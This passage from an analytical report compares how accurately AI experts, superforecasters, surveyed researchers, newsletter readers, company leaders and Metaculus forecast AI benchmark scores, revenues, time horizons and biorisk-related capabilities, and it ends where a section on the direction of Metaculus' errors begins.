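In both fields, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so one group's errors don't discredit the other. But the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject and AI happened to advance quickly. In that case, their advantage would shrink or reverse if progress slowed.

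Across all subjects, pooling forecasts mattered more for accuracy than the choice of group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The experts' advantage didn't extend to every AI question, either. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the most expensive AI training run in 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to the institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which counts experts from all fields. Epoch AI's model started from $60 million, so the experts' forecast for 2024 was about right. But they expected spending to grow by only 6% to 20% a year, not much more than the superforecasters' 6% to 11%, whereas Epoch AI assumed 34% to 91%.

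The experts' initial forecasts of training costs were much higher than the superforecasters'. During the discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. Participants who argued for low figures pointed out that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting spending. If Epoch AI's growth rates were closer to the truth, the discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

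### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Steinhardt's contests began a year before the tournament and covered shorter periods. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts from Hypermind's crowd for four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each. Two were MATH and MMLU. In the third, adversarial CIFAR-10, a model has to recognise pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. In the fourth, Something-Something, it has to identify actions in short videos. These were the forecasts and results for 30 June 2022:

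| Benchmark | Hypermind forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| Something-Something | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |

The average error is +11.6 points, but most of it comes from MATH. On the day the question closed, Google published Minerva, a language model that raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, Hypermind's MATH forecast would have been almost 6 points too high, and the average error would have been about +0.8.

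Even so, the forecasters had clearly not expected anything like Minerva. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict MATH scores for 2026. Minerva's score, reached four years early, was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had seen only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better by 2026. Hypermind's restrictive interface can't explain this, because Samotsvety used different software that allowed any distribution.

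There were no recorded expert forecasts to compare with Hypermind's in this first round. Steinhardt believed most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. The crowd's forecasts for MATH had struck him as surprisingly high, and he considered himself more bullish than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because no model would come close to solving it. Sarma and colleagues cite the contests as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but for the experts in 2022 that evidence consists of impressions and hallway conversations.

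In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the next round. The MATH result in June 2023 was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, a modest underestimate. The Metaculus community made similar forecasts but expected slightly more progress.

Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, and Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74%. The MMLU result still fell far outside their range. On MATH, he thought they had done better than he or Metaculus had, because their range was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind's last place in his ranking therefore depends on one of the two 2023 benchmarks and on its misses the year before.

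Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts may explain some of those misses. One participant thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, their 90% range for MMLU in 2022 would have included the result. On MATH, the same participant was 90% sure that the result would have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit. Another suspected that showing the current score beside the question had led less informed forecasters to make lower forecasts.

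For the tournament's two groups, Steinhardt could only compare their 2024 forecasts with what Metaculus expected in August 2023. If a group's 95th percentile is well placed, the result should exceed it 5% of the time. Metaculus gave much higher chances:

| Group | MATH exceeds the group's 95th percentile | MMLU exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

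The actual results later put the experts ahead of the superforecasters on both benchmarks, as this proxy had.

Steinhardt did better than the experts because his range for MATH in 2024 was wider, and bias had little to do with it. His median was 80.7% and theirs was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, a score that Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of being exceeded. He attributed his wider range to having practised calibration. Correcting the experts' median upward would not have fixed the problem, because their range was too narrow.

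### Biologists and AI

When AI affects another field, the obvious experts to ask may know that field better than they know AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. In one question, participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses.

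Most of them expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so those participants' forecasts were more than five years too late. The test is hard even for specialists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them.

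The experts and the superforecasters made much the same mistake, so choosing between them would have made little difference. The institute had recruited the experts for their knowledge of biology and the superforecasters for their forecasting record in geopolitics, and neither group for knowledge of AI. The result is therefore weaker evidence about AI researchers, but it gives some reason to doubt that specialists in a field affected by AI will foresee AI progress.

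The error also affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on this test. The experts treated this capability as hypothetical when AI already had it or was about to. However, the study asked about 13 possible capabilities, and the experts' forecasts may be less biased, or unbiased, for those that arrive later.

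A later biology study found the opposite. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results of a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

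| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Both groups expected AI to help more than it did. The superforecasters came much closer to the actual success rates, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of resampled versions of the data.

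Most of the virologists' extra error came from greatly overestimating what novices could do with the internet but without AI, perhaps because the tasks seem easier to people who do them regularly. The virologists' and superforecasters' medians differed by 22 points for internet access alone, but the gain they implied from adding AI differed by only 2 points. The trial is therefore poor evidence that superforecasters are less biased about AI, although it is good evidence that virologists misjudge beginners. It also shows that forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate how much AI will help someone in a laboratory.

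### AI speeding up AI research

A 2025 pilot survey helps show where the two groups disagree. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI progress becoming three times faster. The two organisations measured progress by "effective compute", the computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model, so the measure counts better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

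The median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Participants then forecast again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so the two groups almost agreed under that assumption.

The superforecasters' lower figure therefore came largely from doubt that AI would reach that level in time. If we treat their medians as one person's beliefs, that person can't have given AI more than about a 44% chance of reaching it, because 44% of 18% is already 8%. A forecaster who accepts the superforecasters' reasoning but is more confident about AI's abilities would end up close to the experts.

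The two groups also agreed that AI beating human scores on RE-Bench, where the tasks take about a day, would not be very informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much more sceptical about AI's progress on benchmarks. Someone who used the tournament to estimate the superforecasters' bias might have been correcting for an attitude that had already begun to change.

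The experts and superforecasters agreed about AI capabilities but not about their consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

No outcomes are known yet, so the pilot can show only how far the groups agree. METR also warns that the experts were not representative of AI experts in general. They qualified through technical research or experience in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

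### Explaining the gap

One possible reason the experts had a better record on AI is that they heard about new results sooner. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH shortly before the tournament's initial forecasts were due, but the superforecasters initially saw only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. The experts' forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt suggests that some of them may have known about Minerva.

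This explains the initial gap better than the final one. By October, everyone had had three months to learn about Minerva, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's miss on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters raised their forecasts but still ended up well below the experts. Knowing the latest score apparently didn't close the gap, because participants also had to decide whether such a jump could happen again.

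Expert forecasts can leave out the people with the best information, because experts who see results early may be unable to use what they know. One participant in both the tournament and Steinhardt's contest declined to forecast MMLU after seeing GPT-4's result months before the model's release.

Superforecasters' habits may have mattered more. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly in geopolitics, where it usually helps to start from how often similar events have happened and to doubt predictions of dramatic change. AI has few close precedents, and the most obvious is a long history of broken promises. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many colleagues suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments also lists the poor record of past AI predictions, including the futurist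 Ray Kurzweil's, and the claim that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI.

If this account is right, the superforecasters were already informally correcting for bias. They had learned that people tend to expect too much of AI, so they lowered their forecasts just as AI began to exceed expectations.

Differences in effort are a less convincing explanation. Steinhardt suggested that experts performed better in the tournament than in casual conversation because they had to write down numbers and could win money. But the superforecasters faced the same incentives, and about 19% of them dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts.

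More discussion doesn't seem to bring the groups together either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views during the tournament. According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters were converging on one another instead of on the experts. If they did so by deferring to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

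The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Its research director discusses the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). By the end, the participants largely understood each other's arguments, but their views had hardly moved closer. They disagreed more about danger than about capability. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

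Self-selection is harder to rule out. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. Experts also had to commit an unusual amount of time, and half of those who joined dropped out. Those who remained may have expected faster AI progress than their colleagues did.

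Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Concern about risk may therefore have had little effect on the experts' short-range benchmark forecasts, although enthusiasm for AI could still have influenced who signed up.

In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. When the organisers repeated the question in a later survey, the median among 23 AI experts was 5%. The superforecasters' median was about 3% both times. The organisers offered no rewards for accuracy in the later survey, which may explain some of the change, but the first group of experts was so small that the 22-point gap between them and the superforecasters could have come mostly from which five experts answered.

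## Expert surveys and standing panels

When a survey asks hundreds or thousands of people, a handful of them can't determine what it reports as expert opinion, but the organisers still choose whom to invite. Large AI surveys have gone to researchers who had published academic papers, a hand-picked panel and readers of an AI newsletter. These groups have made very different forecasts, sometimes about nearly the same thing.

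### Published researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, and about 15% of those it contacted took part.

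Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. A median from a survey of 1,580 researchers can therefore be based on fewer than 100 answers.

Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each of three fixed years. Others gave the year by which they thought that probability would reach each of three fixed levels. The analysts fitted a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 95%, 45% and 40% chance of happening by 2040. Their average is 60% and their median is 45%, so the group's 50% date will fall before 2040 if the analyst averages the probabilities and after 2040 if the analyst takes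 the median.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts. In two similar-sounding questions, AI Impacts asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues list such differences in framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys because they produce substantially different dates.

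One milestone in the survey was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, the median respondent expected AI to do this in 27 years, or around 2050, as VentureBeat reported. In the December 2024 round, the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecast moved about four years later in a little over a year, although the change could simply reflect differences in who answered.

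In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute subject expertise. The signed error of the 2024 median was therefore about +28 years.

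That figure overstates how surprised the researchers should have been. A median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026, and a forecaster who gave that a 5% chance would have been much less wrong than one who gave it 0.1%. The milestone's outcome is also known only because it came early, as with the Olympiad gold medal.

The error could have come from which researchers replied. AI Impacts checked several kinds of non-response, mainly to find out whether people worried about AI were over-represented. It found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected human-level AI earlier, so a full response would have moved the forecasts slightly earlier. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If so, the forecasts of researchers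 as a whole would have been even further off than those in the survey.

The survey's bias more likely comes from who was invited than from who replied. Publishing at a leading venue shows that someone can do research on some part of AI, which may have little to do with language models or mathematics. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the survey, and their payment didn't depend on accuracy. When AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about 10% chose "a great deal". Grace says readers should treat the results as rough estimates.

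Changes between rounds are also hard to interpret. The 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. ChatGPT's release between the rounds could explain the 13-year shift. But AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six, so some of the shift may have come from surveying a different group of people.

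### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

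In 2025, the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. If the probability rises evenly through the 2030s, it passes 50% in about 2037, about 17 years before the AI Impacts median. Part of that gap comes from the wording, since the panel's question also counted helping to solve a problem, which is easier than solving one. Even so, the panel thought success by 2027 unlikely.

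Choosing a different group on the panel would have made little difference, because superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed far more among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gave 7% by the end of 2027, although he was more bullish than most on other questions. Selecting the best individuals would have helped, but nobody could have identified them because there was almost no track record to go on.

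The institute's panel missed by more, and sooner, on difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%. The signed error for 2026 is therefore at least +19 points, or +39 using Todd's figure.

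A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. When the panellists answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Each problem was worth almost 7 points, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two correct answers. GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate is 33% will often score 12 points higher or lower by chance. The panel clearly underestimated progress, but one good run could account for much of the gap between the forecast and the result.

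Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which he describes as more bullish than most of the panel. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his error. First, progress had sped up after 2024, but he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated each percentage point as equally hard to gain. If scores grow by a steady proportion, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

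The panel's other misses were smaller. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

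### Time horizons and the reversal of the 2022 order

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest recorded horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The first two columns below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the other two are calculated from them.

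| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for an 8-hour horizon | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 85–93 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model's horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast for December and about 20 minutes below the experts'. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. If he is right, the three groups' forecasts will have been 2.5 to 3 hours too low.

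The longer-range answers are odder. The median expert expected the horizon to double about every seven months for the rest of 2026, but then to take three or four years to grow from 3.4 hours to 8. The two medians may come from different people, so they may not describe any one expert's beliefs. Even so, the experts seem either to have expected a sharp slowdown or not to have compared their two answers. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown.

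In the 2022 tournament, the institute had found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. This time, the superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts. They also expected artificial general intelligence sooner, with a median date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much.

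The order hasn't reversed on every question. In late 2025, the experts still tended to expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. They also expected a larger effect on society in spring 2026, when the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that goes up to 10. Credit cards rank 7 on this scale and electricity 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap.

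These are the same people, so a change in membership can't explain the shift. The superforecasters' extra bias in 2022 apparently wasn't a fixed trait. A reader who still chose experts over superforecasters because of the 2022 results would now get a later date for the 8-hour horizon.

One of the panel's early questions about AI scenarios asked participants to forecast how panellists would later judge the amount of progress. The institute's first report treated the answers as ordinary probabilities, but they were forecasts of the share of panellists who would choose each scenario. Someone certain that a quarter of panellists will later choose "rapid progress" should answer 25%, even if they see no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute revised the report after readers objected.

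The 2050 date for artificial general intelligence is also easy to misread, because it is conditional on the event happening before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that happens around 2057.

### Newsletter readers who expected fast progress

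AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, recruited a very different group for its survey about 2025, which Epoch AI analysed. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, while the AI Impacts respondents of 2023 had put the same milestone at 2047.

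| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion | 57.7% |
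| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points | 73.0% |

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, very close to the 80% expected. But only about a third of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The share of OSWorld ranges that contained the result may also be based on the lower result that Epoch AI first published.

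These forecasts were much better than the standing panel's. On FrontierMath, where the two groups answered nearly the same question, the newsletter readers forecast 40% for the end of 2025. More than six months later, most of the panel forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026. The newsletter readers were more junior, but they probably forecast better because so many of them expected fast progress.

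Luck also contributed to the FrontierMath result. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it. Because one group's forecasts were generally too low and the other's too high, the overall median was within a point of the result. If the survey had opened a month later, its median would have been too high.

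Respondents' written reasons suggest why they erred elsewhere. On Cybench, some said only that the tasks seemed hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb, so they forecast a score near 90%. Even the close RE-Bench forecast may have been too low. The result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

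Respondents also gave the probability that each of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise during 2025. Under its 2023 safety framework, the company rated its models from low to critical in four areas of risk.

| Area of risk | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
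| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The mean Brier score for the three scored questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence of bias. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would see all three events happen about 12% of the time, and more often if progress in the three areas is correlated. The largest error was on the biological question. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, which was probably right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility.

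Revenue was the clearest miss, although the survey caused some of the error. The organisers told respondents that the three companies' combined revenue was running at $4.7 billion a year, a figure based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the organisers' figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for around 40% of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

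Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others. The difference was small compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant. The whole group's benchmark forecasts were already about right on average, so a more bullish respondent was as likely to overshoot as to improve. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate if the group had underestimated every benchmark.

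Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, little better than the median. For the end of 2026, she expected a FrontierMath score of perhaps 80%, which AI had passed by September. She also expected combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Her errors seem to depend more on the subject than on general optimism or pessimism, so even a very good forecaster's overall record may not reliably show whether their next forecast will be too high or too low.

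### Company leaders

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that treating their six-month predictions as predictions for six to 18 months ahead would have worked well.

His ranking of experts above superforecasters fits the panel's earlier forecasts better than its spring 2026 time-horizon forecasts, in which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. His claim about company leaders is harder to check because these leaders rarely answer the same questions as anyone else. They make statements in interviews and essays instead, so an analyst has to decide which ones to count.

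Company leaders look much worse under a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

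The site deliberately collects the predictions that get the most attention, and these are likely to be the boldest. Suppose a leader's many predictions are right on average, with some too early and some too late. If journalists repeat only the most dramatic ones, those will mostly be too early, and the leader will look biased. The site's 20% success rate is also based on only five settled cases, so it is very weak evidence about leaders in general.

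Scoring predictions as hits or misses also hides underestimation of progress. Suppose a leader predicts that AI will do something within six months. If it takes two months, the prediction counts as a hit, although progress was faster than the leader expected. If it takes 12 months, the prediction counts as a miss, although it was only six months too early. Todd's method accounts for the length of a delay, so he can treat a late arrival as a small error when the site counts it as a failure.

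Many statements can't be scored. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which sets no deadline. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes the journalist Kevin Roose's forecast that one or more companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 to have created artificial general intelligence. A company could make that forecast true just by making the claim, whatever its models can do.

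The result also depends on who counts as a company leader. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". A list limited to current chief executives would leave this success out of the leaders' record.

An aggressive forecast can also be too high on one subject and too low on another. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters outside the large AI companies, described unusually fast progress. According to Todd, overall progress has been about 70–90% as fast. But in the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

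Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is therefore plausible for short-range predictions about capability but hard to extend to longer-range ones. A prediction for five years ahead would mean five to six years if leaders are up to 12 months too early whatever the deadline, but five to 15 years if things take up to three times as long as they say. His examples cover only 18 months, so they can't show which is right.

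Company leaders may be optimistic partly because investors and customers reward confidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Fortune (2025) that the gap between academics and industry leaders may reflect who chooses which career. People who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to work on them at a company, so industry leaders could be more optimistic than academics even without exaggerating.

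Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Staff may know more about coming models than outsiders, which would make their forecasts more accurate. Or they may have joined Anthropic because they already expected fast progress, which would make their forecasts higher whether or not those forecasts were right.

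## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets publish each question in advance and keep the wrong forecasts along with the right ones. This gives them a more complete record than company leaders, who choose which predictions to make, or journalists, who choose which ones to repeat. Their bias on AI should therefore be easier to measure. However, most of the published evidence concerns one platform, Metaculus, and questions that resolved before mid-2023.

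### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For yes/no questions, Metaculus publishes a median called the Community Prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight. It can therefore reflect news before most users return to the question. Suppose five users give a milestone 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 50%. The ordinary median is 15%. If the two highest forecasts were made after a surprising result and each counts three times as much as an older one, the weighted median is 40%.

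On numeric questions, Metaculus averages users' probability distributions, giving more weight to recent ones. Suppose four of five users are sure that a benchmark score will stay below 60%, and the fifth is sure that it will pass 80%. With equal weights, the average gives a 20% chance of passing 80%. If Metaculus had instead asked the yes/no question "Will the score pass 80%?", the median answer would have been zero. Whether a bullish minority has any influence can therefore depend on the question's format.

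The Metaculus Prediction weighted users by their record and extremised the result. In 2023, Metaculus compared it with the Community Prediction on all its resolved AI questions. For numeric and date questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast as a set of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both CRPS and Brier scores.

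| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| 50%, or an even spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted version was 12% better on yes/no questions but 7% worse on the others. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, explained that the community was already overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and extremising made the overconfidence worse. Metaculus applied the weights and the extremising together, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the weights. They also don't show whether either version underestimated AI, because both measures penalise errors in either direction.

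### Did Metaculus beat chance?

Metaculus published its analysis partly to answer critics who had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of yes/no questions and called the community's performance "near chance". Metaculus replied that the score was 0.207 on the full set, and that random guessing would have scored 0.33. It added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score worse than 0.207 on events whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

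This is a good defence against the charge of miscalibration, but it doesn't show that the community knew much about which milestones would happen. In the 2021 study of Metaculus' AI questions, 11 of 41 possible developments (27%) occurred. Someone who gave all 41 a probability of 27% would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. The comparison is harsh because nobody could have known the 27% in advance. Still, a forecast can beat giving every event a 50% chance mainly because most of the proposed events are unlikely.

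### The direction of Metaculus' errors

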